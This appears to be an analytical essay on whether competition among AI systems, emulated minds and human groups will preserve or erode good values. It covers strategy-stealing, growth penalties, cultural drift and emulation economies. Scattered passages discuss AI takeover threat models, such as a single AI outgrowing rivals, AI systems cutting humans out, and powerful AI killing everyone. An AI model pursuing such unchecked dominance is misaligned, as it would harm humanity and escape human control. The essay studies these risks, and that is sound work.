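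Fanatics can be patient too. Members of a religious or nationalist movement may care a great deal about the next thousand years and have terrible aims for them. Suppose altruists begin with 1 per cent of all resources and grow by 50 per cent each period, fanatics begin with 0.2 per cent and grow by 80 per cent, and everyone else stays the same size. The fanatics overtake the altruists in the ninth period, but the altruists' share of the total keeps rising until the twelfth, when it reaches about 28 per cent, and then falls towards zero. The growth rates are invented, and fanatics may not grow faster in reality. But in this example, the altruists' rising share would at first have looked like good evidence for Christiano's prediction.

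### Races that nobody wants

Carlsmith calls arms races and other contests that every party regrets *negative-sum*. These contests don't refute strategy-stealing as he understands it, because two countries in an arms race may both keep their share of world power while losing the money they spend on weapons. He hopes better technology will make it easier for such countries to agree to stop.

In a true failure of strategy-stealing, by contrast, a rival gains an advantage that people with good values can't copy without defeating their own purpose. Carlsmith's main example is growth-only values. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy lets an expanding civilisation reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A paperclip-maker wouldn't do it, since it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and it would gladly sign a treaty banning this. An agent that values only growth would burn the galaxy and has no reason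 to sign. Whether faster expansion really requires burning so much is a question about physics.

In discussion after his talk, Carlsmith conceded that this example is a little unfair, because he can choose any rival from the space of all possible values, and it would be very surprising if none of them had an advantage over good ones. Only some of those values will ever actually compete, and growth-only agents may never appear. Gradual change is still a worry. If valuing growth a little for its own sake makes a group grow a little faster, selection will push groups toward doing so, even if none of them starts out valuing only growth.

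### More ordinary handicaps

Carlsmith also lists handicaps that apply against less exotic rivals. The most familiar is that good people won't lie, cheat or steal, but a ruthless competitor will. However, honest people can find it easier to make allies, and a bad rival may have taboos of its own. The size of the handicap also depends on what a group's morality forbids. Ruling out a few specific acts removes a few options, while a group that won't use force even in self-defence may lose everything.

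If the most effective way to run an economy involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny, people who copy it cause the harm they wanted to prevent. They can't make up for this simply by spending well later, because the harm happens while they are gathering the resources. Optimists reply that liberal societies have turned out to be the most competitive, but Carlsmith thinks that about a century of evidence is a rather small sample of the political systems that might exist.

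People with good values may also have to protect biological humans, who need food, air and safety. A machine that cares only about paperclips has no such dependants. The expense might be trivial for a very rich civilisation, but an enemy can threaten the humans, for example with an engineered disease. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who is fairly sympathetic to strategy-stealing, accepts that people might have to live in sealed bunkers, cut off from outside ideas, for their side to stay competitive.

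Some values may also spread more easily by persuasion than others, whatever their merits. Christiano notes that groups find it easier to coordinate around simple goals, and "Make more of us" is easier to explain than a view that balances freedom, happiness and beauty. Less reflective agents might also get ahead because they don't stop to ask whether their plan will cause suffering, even if they would be horrified to learn that it did. The economists' results offer some reassurance, since in complete markets people with wrong beliefs tend to lose their wealth. But those losses come from mistakes about which events will happen, not from failing to notice that a profitable plan is cruel.

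Carlsmith's list also includes agents that don't care whether their values change, so they can save the resources others use to prevent it. This advantage has become the basis of a much more general argument that values and competition may never "decouple", or stop influencing each other.

That argument starts from the idea that agents who value hard work will beat agents who value pleasure. A defender of strategy-stealing replies that sensible pleasure-lovers will work hard now and enjoy themselves later. But this works only if they can be sure that their later selves, and the successors they build, will still want to enjoy themselves. Checking a successor takes time, especially if it has a new and more powerful kind of mind. Agents who are happy for any successor to have power can skip most of the checks, build the new mind first and send copies everywhere. Similarly, some countries founded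 colonies that later broke with them, and a few of those colonies became hugely influential.

Selection would favour some middle level of faithfulness rather than complete indifference, since agents whose successors are nothing like them pass nothing on. Values would keep drifting and competing. The anonymous essay that develops this argument gives it at least a 30 per cent chance of being right. It also presents this result as somewhat reassuring, because a machine with a fanatically fixed goal would face the same disadvantage. Its rough guess is that a future belonging to such successors would be worth about a tenth of one in which humans stayed in control.

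How much this matters depends on how much effort it takes to check a successor's values. The essay notes that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that enforce conformity most strictly. That is weak evidence about machines, because humans have never been able to copy values accurately, however hard they tried. If software minds could verify their copies with little effort, rivals would gain very little by skipping the check. In a comment below Christiano's 2013 essay, a reader asked why stable, far-sighted agents would outcompete short-sighted rivals with drifting values, or even survive alongside them. Christiano replied that an opponent who can't reason about the future looks weak in the long run, unless it first wins some irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. He gave humanity an over 50 per cent chance, but not 90, of getting through the transition to machine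 minds with its long-term values intact. The reader answered that the stable agents humans manage to build in time might be too inefficient to compete.

### Threats that only one side can make

Carlsmith's handicaps mostly come from things that good agents refuse to do or have to protect. In 2026 Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the strategy-stealing assumption, argued that it can also fail between two agents who care only about outcomes, because most real contests don't have a prize of fixed size. He illustrates this with a small game between A and B, who value the possible results as follows.

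| Result | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can surrender, pass the turn to B, or press a button that ends the game. If A surrenders, B wins. If A presses the button, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise both lose. If A passes, B has the same three options, with B's button giving B the 60 per cent chance. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

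On B's turn, pressing would be worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B would press. A can predict this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

A has the same button as B and moves first, yet B wins without taking any risk. B can credibly threaten to press because it doesn't care whether A wins or both lose. A does care whether B wins or both lose, so it can't make the same threat credibly without giving up that concern. The problem is limited, though, because A surrenders only when it values B's victory highly enough. Here B's victory is worth two-thirds as much to A as its own. If it were worth less than 1.8 to A, A would press the button, and both would face a 40 per cent chance of ruin.

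Dai thinks the possibility of a destructive war is enough to create this situation in real life, because the more altruistic side can't make the same threats of mutual destruction. Christiano's list also includes threats, as well as a related problem with public goods. A small group has less reason than a large one to pay for preventing extinction, but it benefits just as much if someone else pays, so it can spend its money on growing.

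Greenblatt replied that the parties are competing for a nearly fixed prize if people have solved AI alignment and care mostly about long-run resources. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a physical process that could destroy everything. He also expected the parties to avoid wasteful races fairly easily by bargaining, because he thinks values strongly focused on growth alone are unlikely. Dai answered that easy bargaining doesn't restore strategy-stealing. In his game, nobody presses the button and nothing is wasted, but the more cautious player still loses. He seems to be right, because the terms of a bargain depend on what each side would do without one.

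Another participant defended the strategy-stealing assumption more modestly, as a baseline. They said people use it to ask what would make it fail in a particular case, and by how much, rather than taking it for granted. Only about two of the eleven failures Christiano lists come from the lack of a fixed prize. This is a good reason to keep using the idea, but a baseline with eleven known exceptions can't by itself give anyone confidence that good values will keep their share.

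### When to stop competing

Strategy-stealing has a further difficulty even if good agents can copy everything their rivals do. The fastest way to grow is to reinvest everything, so anyone who copies it must put off every good use of resources that doesn't also help them grow. Suppose one group spends 1 per cent of its holdings each year on music, leisure and care for the weak, and an otherwise identical rival spends nothing on them. After 500 years the first group has less than 1 per cent as much as the second. It can keep up only by going without these things for all 500 years.

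If the competition never ends, waiting another year always looks better than spending now, and a group that always waits never does any good with its resources. Groups with good values could then control 99 per cent of all resources forever without making the world any better than if they had lost. So copying the fastest strategy helps only if the waiting eventually stops. That could happen because the competitors reach an agreement, a singleton forms, or nothing is left to win. It could also happen if the situation becomes defence-dominant, meaning a group can protect its holdings with a small part of them and spend the rest as it likes. Carl Shulman has made this kind of case for civilisations that settle space.

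Assadi gives much the same conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future. Even with strategy-stealing, then, competition still has to end, or at least become harmless. But if strategy-stealing lets good values keep their share until then, they will still have a large influence on the final settlement, so nobody has to fix them now.

But a group that postpones acting on its values also has to keep them in the meantime. Carlsmith notes that people can come to value for its own sake what they first wanted only as a means, and that selection would favor those who come to value growth this way. A group that has lived for thousands of years as if only expansion mattered might no longer want anything else by the time it was safe to stop. Copying its values accurately would help, but a group that can do this well enough has already come close to locking them in.

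Many people might not agree to wait, since most care more about their own lives and their children's than about the world in ten thousand years. In an exchange with Dai, Christiano suggested that the strategy-stealing assumption should cover only people's long-term preferences. If rivals care more about the long term than humans do, they gain a one-time advantage, and after that strategy-stealing works as before. Dai called this too glib, since even a one-time loss of ground could destroy much of the future's potential value. Christiano didn't dispute that danger, and said he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to ruin it.

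## The case for leaving values open to competition

Robin Hanson doesn't expect today's values to remain as prevalent in the future, and this doesn't trouble him much. He finds the kind of modest change that competition brings good enough. He has preferences about what his descendants will care about, but he doesn't think any outcome he finds plausible would justify handing the world to a single ruler.

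He argues partly from the record so far. Competition has governed life on Earth for about four billion years, and he thinks the lives of animals with brains, and of the hundred billion or so humans who have lived, have on average been worth living. Bostrom's point about lucky planets only partly answers this, because it explains why any observers would look back on a history without extinction but not why their lives would be pleasant. Still, the average is very hard to judge, since most animals die young, and even if past lives were good, future ones might not be.

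Hanson also asks which values should stay the same. Hardly anyone wants to freeze tastes in music or clothes. Hanson wouldn't find it terrible if our descendants communicated mostly by text, lost interest in sound, and left music to a minority while they enjoyed other arts. Anyone who wants to lock in values has to choose how general those values should be, broader than musical styles but narrower than the bare wish to have descendants, and explain why everyone else should accept that choice. One possible answer, drawn from Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, is to protect conscious, enjoyable lives and let musical tastes change.

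But one of Hanson's own predictions makes "modest" hard to accept. He expects that competition will fairly soon, on evolutionary timescales, produce descendants who value reproduction directly and in the abstract, and that their values will then no longer need to change. Such agents sound a lot like the growth-only agents that worry Carlsmith.

People often conflate three claims that can support an optimistic view of competition. The first is the historical claim that competition produced the values people have now. The second is a forecast that competition will keep producing values that people today would endorse. The third and boldest is the moral principle that whatever competition produces is good. Someone can accept the historical claim and reject the other two.

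### Where human values came from

In a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego, the AI researcher Beren Millidge responded to a fear he associates with the blogger Scott Alexander, that when huge numbers of agents compete for bare subsistence, they lose every value that doesn't help them multiply. Millidge argued that this kind of competition can't always destroy values, because humans came out of it.

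One argument for leaving values open to competition starts with plankton. Many kinds coexist, even though they compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, where one might expect a single best kind to replace all the others. An organism has limited energy, so getting better at one thing usually means getting worse at another. Each new species also creates openings for others. And when one species becomes very common, its rivals gain more by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage (*frequency-dependent selection*). So harsh competition can produce variety, but plankton presumably don't have values, and people fear losing more than variety.

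Millidge explains values by the advantages of cooperation. A group that works together can usually beat the same number of individuals working alone, so selection favoured the dispositions that hold groups together. Affection and friendship secure help in bad times. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy helps stop anyone becoming too powerful for the others to restrain. Play and curiosity lead animals to explore. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas that people can teach, such as duty, charity and justice. Millidge does not credit slack, or relief from competitive pressure, with producing these values. He thinks that populations with slack simply drift, and that most random changes are for the worse.

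The historical claim is true only if selection explains why people hold the particular values they do, not just why they have values at all. Selection explains affection and anger quite well. But one of Millidge's readers objected that there were many ways evolution could have got humans to reproduce, and that it might have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Other values, such as monasticism, seem to have little to do with reproductive success.

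Hanson also thinks cultures drift when selection weakens, but he expects some of the drift to be predictable. In *Our Big Oops*, he suggests that weaker selection is returning people to the habits of foragers, with less religion, less self-control and fewer children, but also more leisure, more democracy and less war. Weaker selection may therefore be partly responsible for the leisure and democracy that some people value.

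### When competition produces cooperation

The forecast needs the circumstances that favoured human kindness to continue, or something equivalent to replace them. Millidge lists six conditions.

- Agents have roughly equal power, so a coalition can restrain any one of them. A singleton has no such check.
- Their dealings can benefit both sides. Two agents with completely opposed goals have nothing to trade.
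- Cheating is possible, and agents need ways to prevent it. Millidge thinks many human values exist for this purpose and would fade if nobody could cheat.
- Agents meet repeatedly, remember each other and have reputations. If two agents will never meet again, betrayal may pay, but over many meetings it does better to cooperate, punish betrayal and then forgive.
- They can communicate well enough to negotiate.
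- They can't calculate everything. "Do not steal" is a useful rule for someone who can't work out, each time, whether a theft would pay.

Advanced AI systems might not meet all of these conditions. One system might become stronger than all the others combined. Two single-minded systems, one devoted to paperclips and the other to staplers, would find less to trade than two humans with many interests. Minds that can read each other's thoughts may not need honesty as a virtue, and minds that can merge may not bargain at all. With enough computing power, an agent could keep recalculating whether and when to betray its partners, even if it never found betrayal worthwhile.

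Some of these changes would make cooperation easier while removing the reasons for the values that now support it. Millidge thinks AI systems might cooperate far better than humans because they could share thoughts directly, remember every betrayal and inspect each other's code. He may well be right, but such a society could be peaceful and productive and still have no kindness in it.

A reader of the talk made this objection more precise by drawing two distinctions. An agent may care about friendship for its own sake or only as a means to something else. If only as a means, it may cooperate out of habit or work out the benefits afresh each time. Millidge's rules of thumb are habits that serve other goals, and people drop such habits easily. A child learns to ask its parents for lifts and stops when this no longer helps. Someone who puts on high heels quickly abandons a way of walking that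 has worked for decades. Similarly, an agent that cooperates only because it benefits from it will stop when the benefit ends, and habit will delay the betrayal only a little. The same applies to curiosity, since a mind that can plan can decide to explore without enjoying it.

This seems to me the most damaging objection to the forecast.

Competition may not erode friendship, because partners have reason to prefer a friend who will stay loyal even when betrayal would benefit that friend. If minds become readable, real friends might win more allies than calculating ones, and selection could then favour real friendship. But a calculating mind might earn the same trust without affection, by binding itself to a contract that others can check.

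Cooperation also may not benefit everyone. Humans cooperate with other humans of similar power, but another reader pointed out that their treatment of other species is not encouraging. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, yet hardly anyone cares about a company for its own sake, and a world containing only companies would be dead. Millidge accepted much of this. He replied that competition can produce goodness, and did in humans, but not systematically, and that the cooperation it produces needn't include humans.

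Hanson (2025) defends a weaker forecast in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. He thinks past selection probably tells us something about later desires, and that joy is probably common among minds. He was reviewing a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody can predict a mind's desires from the process that shaped it, so powerful AI would probably kill everyone. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would count against any descendants whom selection had changed, human or not.

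Readers of the review disagreed about how much one can predict from selection. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because evolved detectors of useful things like calories are imprecise and new products can trigger them. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have derived poetry, chess or comedy in the same way. Another reader quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry on dogs, which are mostly gentle because breeders rejected the aggressive ones. Selection can favour gentleness if whoever controls reproduction wants it, but nobody has that control in the futures that worry Bostrom.

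### What a world of growth-only values would contain

If the forecast fails completely, growth-only values win. Carlsmith asks how bad that would be, and regrets calling agents with such values "locusts", because the word suggests mindless pests. These agents would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outthink their rivals, so good things that help with growth might survive.

Knowledge looks like the value safest from competition. Agents in a growth race would keep learning and trying to get smarter, though they would probably neglect subjects with no use, such as most of history. But this holds only while the race continues. An audience member suggested that a superintelligence might instead release a crude self-replicating blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith replied that smarter competitors would probably beat the blight eventually, but he didn't rule it out.

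Consciousness might also survive competition if every mind that models itself is conscious, which Carlsmith thinks is possible. Even then, there might be few whole minds in the economy Bostrom describes, where mental modules are rented.

Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure. If pleasure is just what it's like for an agent to get what it wants, then a world full of successful agents would contain plenty of it. But competing agents also fail, and the same theory would seem to make their failures painful. He takes seriously the possibility that such a world would contain so much suffering that it would be worse than an empty one.

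Carlsmith isn't convinced that beauty follows from good design. It seems to in a gazelle, but missiles aren't very beautiful and factories are only okay. On friendship, he thinks competition may to some extent reward being nice to others, but he doubts it would reward being nice to the weak.

A growth-only world might at least be varied. There may be no single best competitor, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The winner can also depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Such a world might therefore look like a changing ecosystem, as in Millidge's plankton example. Carlsmith compares it to nature today, about which people have mixed feelings.

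The reason for pessimism about all these goods is that when two things usually go together, pushing very hard on only one of them tends to separate them. Carlsmith thinks the result could be bad enough that people shouldn't just let it happen. Someone could avoid the inquiry by adopting the principle that whatever wins is good. That requires either valuing power for its own sake, which Carlsmith rejects, or believing that power and goodness are ultimately the same. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who saw evolution as a movement towards God, came close to the second view. Without such a belief, anyone who accepts the principle has to approve of Bostrom's plague. Hanson doesn't rely on the principle, and his fears about the present would make little sense if he did.

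### The danger of having no rivals

Those fears concern what happens when competition stops. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that some systems improve with age while others decay. Software becomes tangled as programmers add features, until changing it is so expensive that they start from scratch. Laws grow more complicated, and rulers only occasionally have them simplified, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. But whole biospheres, and industries with many firms, keep innovating as new parts replace those that decay. If a world government decayed, there would be no outside government to replace it.

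The evidence is suggestive at best. Hanson himself cites research showing that a firm's chance of dying doesn't depend on its age. He also cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. But most of those states had neighbours, so their history doesn't show how long a state without neighbours would last. Hanson presents the matter as an open question and wonders whether a very simple and modular world government might avoid the problem. Bostrom's minimal singleton might qualify, though its taxes and subsidies would have to cover every kind of mind.

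Hanson raises a related worry about the philosopher William MacAskill, who warns in *What We Owe the Future* that some group might use advanced AI to impose its values permanently. MacAskill would like humanity to hold a "long reflection", lasting centuries if necessary, to work out safely what is worth wanting before anyone does anything irreversible. He also suggests limiting how large any one country can become.

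In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson complains that MacAskill's book mixes up two processes. An immortal power with stable values could take over the world, or long competition could make the fittest values the most common without any takeover. He thinks immortality alone makes neither a takeover nor stable values likely. Cities and clubs can outlive their members indefinitely, but their values change greatly. Software is also potentially immortal, but its values often change and it consistently decays. A takeover would require something else, such as a single AI suddenly outgrowing everyone else, which Hanson considers unlikely.

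Hanson's more important objection is to the remedy, because any power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to stop nations from outgrowing each other, might also be strong enough to impose its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He says MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. That is a little harsh, because MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to keep other values open. But Hanson's objection still stands on this point, because describing the paradox doesn't explain how to stop those institutions from abusing their position.

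### Cultural drift

Hanson has recently made the much stronger claim that the lack of selection is already doing damage. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer fast enough to handle its speed and the bends in the road. Likewise, a culture stays adaptive, meaning able to sustain and reproduce itself, if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in its surroundings and its own norms.

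Three hundred years ago, Hanson says, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly. War, famine and disease often destroyed the ones that went wrong, and neighbours replaced them. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then largely into one global elite culture. Peace and wealth have weakened this selection, while economic change has sped up and activists have changed norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. Businesses and technologies still face plenty of competition, but Hanson worries about shared norms that no individual can easily change. He thinks falling birth rates are the clearest sign that these norms have gone wrong.

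He projects that the world's population and economy will peak and decline, and that innovation will then almost stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every 20 years, could eventually dominate. At that rate, a group of 300,000 would grow to almost ten billion in three centuries, though this assumes that nearly all the children stay and have large families themselves.

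The forecast about innovation is also doubtful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that Charles Jones, whose economic model Hanson cites, said his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think universities and other specialised institutions make innovation less dependent on population size. Boyd said he would worry more if there were only 100,000 people. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics.

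*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* questions from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that can't sustain itself, the post argues, selection has worked as it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their present culture that its successors would discard. He had earlier named liberal attitudes among the likely losses. That concern is reasonable, but it concedes premise 3 for at least one case, since the values that spread fastest here are not the ones he wants to keep.

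He can still say that adaptiveness matters as a means. People who want to achieve anything through their descendants need to have descendants, so a culture that cares about truth or freedom also needs to reproduce. This is sensible advice for anyone with good values, but it doesn't support leaving the choice of values to competition.

Hanson's proposed solutions have moved the same way. Reviving war, poverty and disease would restore selection, but he recognises that it would do severe harm. In *the end of culture*, he says the most promising fixes would "replace accidental variation and selection of culture with deliberate steering". People would have to learn to manage cultures, build governments that can achieve the goals they are given, and come to value adaptation more. He suggests setting up betting markets on the future success of small groups, and rewarding or firing their leaders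 as the estimates rise or fall. He also suggests letting capitalism run far more of life, including fertility and government.

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that market competition among AI systems might end cultural drift without anyone having to persuade humans, as long as people don't protect the systems from the market or force them to follow human culture. One reader asked why anyone would want this, since the obvious adaptation for such systems is to cut humans out. Another complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" in several senses. A culture can spread widely while its members have few children, and an AI system can be profitable without helping a culture spread or raising its birth rate.

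Deliberate steering also brings back the question of who steers. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson admits he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values. The better governments become at steering culture, the more harm such a government could do.

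## How fast competition would change values, with emulated minds as the test case

The fear that competition will ruin the future and the hope that it will keep producing decent values both rest on the assumption that competition can change values fast enough to matter. This requires three conditions. First, the competitors' values must differ. Second, those values must pass on fairly faithfully, from parent to child or from a mind to its copy, because otherwise an advantage can't build up over generations. Third, the holders of some values must keep growing faster than the holders of others. If any of these conditions is missing, values will drift without consistent direction, however intense the competition.

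### The growth penalty

The difference in growth is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose two groups earn the same rate of return on what they own. One group, the rivals, reinvests all of it. The other group holds good values and spends a fraction w of its returns on what it cares about, such as leisure, art or looking after people who can't repay it. If the rivals' resources grow at a rate r, the second group's resources grow at (1 − w) × r. So by the time the rivals have multiplied their resources by some factor G, the holders of good values have multiplied theirs by only G^(1 − w). Dividing one by the other gives the growth penalty:

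new odds of good values = old odds ÷ G^w

The odds are the resources behind good values divided by the resources behind their rivals. If the two amounts start equal, the share behind good values becomes 1 / (1 + G^w).

| Fraction spent (w) | Share left after rivals grow 100-fold | After a billionfold | After 10^20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 45% | 39% |
| 10% | 39% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.003% | 0.00000001% |

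The formula doesn't include time. Growth by a factor of a billion is about 30 doublings, and good values lose the same share whether those doublings take three years or three million. Faster growth makes the loss happen sooner, which matters a lot to anyone hoping to prevent it, but doesn't make it larger. A group that spends nothing on its goals while the growth lasts has w = 0 and loses no share, which is why defenders of strategy-stealing recommend waiting.

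The fraction w is a share of a group's returns, not of everything it owns. If a group's holdings return 5 per cent a year and it spends 1 per cent of the holdings each year, w is 20 per cent, which is a heavy burden over many doublings. A group whose w is 1 per cent is fairly safe. Its rivals would have to grow by a factor of about 10^200 to push it from half of all resources down to 1 per cent. Growth by a factor of 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, would still leave the group with about 14 per cent.

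The model is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that no group takes anything from another, though a group with a growing lead might be tempted to, and that technology never changes which practices produce the most growth. It also assumes that children copy their parents' values perfectly. In reality, some children of growth-minded parents would take up music, and a steady trickle of such converts would keep good values from disappearing entirely, though converts in the other direction would speed up their decline. There is no trade in the model, so a slow-growing group can't charge its rivals for something they badly need. The model also treats spending and investment as separate, but rest often helps people work better, and to that extent it is an investment.

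### Hanson's emulation economy

Emulations would meet two of the conditions far better than humans do. A copy starts with exactly the values of the original, and Bostrom suggests that a population of copies could double in days or less. Hanson (1994) predicts in *If Uploads Come First* that cheap, fast copying might once again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values. Wages would fall, though total wealth should rise.

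Wages would fall because anyone could make another worker. Suppose a skilled emulation can earn 50 dollars an hour, and the computer it runs on rents for 1 dollar. Each new copy then makes a profit of 49 dollars an hour, so people keep starting copies. Each one pushes wages down by competing for work and pushes rents up by competing for computers. Shulman writes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that in a perfectly competitive market this continues until an emulation earns just enough to pay for its hardware, bandwidth and other running costs. A guaranteed minimum income would not prevent this. Bostrom points out that a programme that paid every emulation such an income and let them copy themselves without limit would go bankrupt very quickly, even in a booming economy.

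Humans might still do well. The economist Bryan Caplan reported on the economics site Econlib that he and Hanson had nearly agreed on this after a conversation. By his account, wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, but humans would still consume much more than that, while the far more numerous machines would earn only enough to subsist. Presumably the humans would live on what they owned.

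In the scenario of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, the world economy doubles every few weeks. Reason magazine's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, reports a baseline of at least one doubling a month, compared with one about every 15 years today. Nearly all workers would be copies of about 1,000 people, in competing clans that might each have billions or even trillions of members.

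The estimate of monthly doubling comes from a historical pattern. According to a 2015 article in Angle Journal, the economy grew at a steady pace within each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. Each transition between eras took less than one of the old doubling times and left the economy growing more than a hundred times faster. A hundredfold speed-up from a doubling time of 15 years gives one of 55 days, and a somewhat bigger speed-up gives a month. But there have been only two such transitions, which isn't much to extrapolate from. In a 2016 post on Econlib, Caplan called monthly doubling an extraordinary claim and said Hanson had no extraordinary evidence for it.

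If the monthly figure is right and w is 10 per cent, good values would fall from half of all resources to 1 per cent in 66 doublings, or about five and a half years. At one doubling every 15 years, the same fall would take about a thousand years. A government that took a decade to negotiate a treaty would therefore be too late at the monthly rate, though it would have plenty of time at the slower one.

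Even in the fast case, the change may not feel fast to the emulations, because most of them would run much faster than human brains. For a mind that ran a thousand times faster, five and a half years would feel like 5,500, which is longer than recorded history. Emulations who worried about their values would have time to notice the change, argue about it and organise against it, even if humans didn't.

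The growth might also stop before good values had fallen that far. Sixty-six doublings would make the economy about 10^20 times larger. Humanity now uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts of power and the Sun gives off roughly 4 × 10^26, so if energy use kept pace with the economy, it would reach the Sun's whole output after about 44 doublings. Good values would have between 4 and 5 per cent at that point. More efficient computers or settling other stars would allow more growth, but nobody can reach other stars within a few years.

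Selection could eliminate good values even after total wealth stopped growing. In the growth-penalty model, people who spend 10 per cent on music still get richer every year, but more slowly than their rivals. At subsistence wages, an emulation that earns exactly its running costs by working all day will fall 10 per cent short if it spends a tenth of the day on music, and a rival can then outbid it for the computer it runs on. It would survive only if it owned property, found a patron, or worked well enough after the music to make up for the lost time.

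The largest change in values might come before any of this, when someone chooses whom to copy. Employers could search all eight billion people for the 1,000 whose characters suited them best, or one in eight million. Values could then change at once, without selection acting on small differences over many generations. After that, selection might slow down for a while, because exact copies of 1,000 people offer little variety, until the copies diverged through experience or someone started editing them.

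### Whether such lives would be good

In a passage that Caplan quotes in a post on Econlib (2016), Hanson tries to make this world's near-subsistence wages less frightening by reminding readers that almost all animals have lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. Caplan thinks reassurances like this consistently backfire. People who find the poverty of the past terrible will not feel better on learning that it is coming back for trillions of minds, though those who agree with Hanson that most past lives were worth living have less reason to worry.

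Caplan also doubts that the workers would be much like us. Hanson bases many of his predictions on the premise that emulations would behave like the humans they were copied from. But only a tiny, carefully chosen group would be copied, and Caplan, in his Econlib (2016) critique, expects employers to choose the most robot-like people available, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If so, he says, most of Hanson's details are roughly the opposite of what would happen. This is a good objection to Hanson's social forecasts, but it also weakens the case for pitying the emulations, because people who love working and want little else might enjoy an existence that most of us would hate. They might also bring very little friendship, art or play into the world.

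Selection for hard work could produce either happy or anxious workers. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Either motive could keep them working, and their employers might make the same profit in both cases.

In a 1994 article, Hanson predicts that most emulations would value their lives even when those lives were hard or short. He is probably right, since minds that didn't want to live would leave fewer copies. But their wish to live would be weak evidence that their lives were good, because competition would produce that wish in a miserable population too. Assadi sees the same difficulty in asking the inhabitants of any evolutionary future whether they approve of it.

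People also disagree about whether emulated minds could enjoy or suffer anything. One of Caplan's readers took him to believe that computers can never be conscious. On that view, the emulation economy would be a very productive version of Bostrom's uninhabited society, and the length of the working day wouldn't matter.

Scott Alexander's fear about competition for bare subsistence, which Millidge set out to answer, fits the emulation economy very closely. In his review of Hanson's book, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Alexander recalled that Hanson's ideas first struck him as impossible, then stayed with him for years. If Alexander's fear is right, even a pleasant emulation economy would be temporary. The first copies might have jokes and hobbies because the people they came from had them, but any descendant that could do without them would have slightly more resources for making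 copies.

A last complication is that most emulations would be temporary copies, made for a brief task and deleted when it was finished, according to the summary in *The Age of Em*. Whole teams would usually be copied together, so a new copy would start work among people it already knew. Whether deletion is death or only the loss of some memories depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Shulman gives a reason to think that competition would favour minds that see it as memory loss.

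### Copies that act as one

Shulman asks what happens if some emulations don't mind being deleted. He defines a *superorganism* as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, somewhat as worker bees do. He thinks these groups would have such large advantages that they could become most of the emulation population.

One advantage is that they could always work at their best. People's productivity varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom. The group could save an emulation when it was freshest, then start a copy from that saved state for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. A business couldn't work this way with emulations who cared about their own individual survival, because they would try to avoid being deleted.

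Superorganisms could also experiment on themselves. They might train thousands or millions of copies of one member by different methods, keep the best performer as the model for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could also test the equivalent of drugs or brain surgery on copies, although most such changes would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. The gains from better training would accumulate, whereas always working from a fresh copy would improve performance only once.

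The same method could keep values fixed. All copies of a saved mind start with its loyalties, which the group could test thoroughly, through staged situations and by inspecting the software, before relying on them. Copies would normally grow apart as they had different experiences, but members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted before their values had time to change. The group could keep producing any number of workers with the same values indefinitely.

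In a superorganism of emulated minds, going back to a saved copy is the most productive way to work, and it also keeps values stable with almost no extra effort. This weakens the argument that agents who don't care about their successors' values will always have an advantage because they save the effort of checking. But that holds best for short jobs. A scientist who needs ten years to master a problem can't keep restarting from the same copy without losing what they have learned. They would have to save new versions along the way, each a little different from the last, and the group would have to check again whether the scientist still wanted the same things.

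Someone would have to agree to all this, but among billions of possible candidates, some surely would. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who thinks only psychological continuity matters may see being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than a drunken evening that left no memories. Others may see it as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

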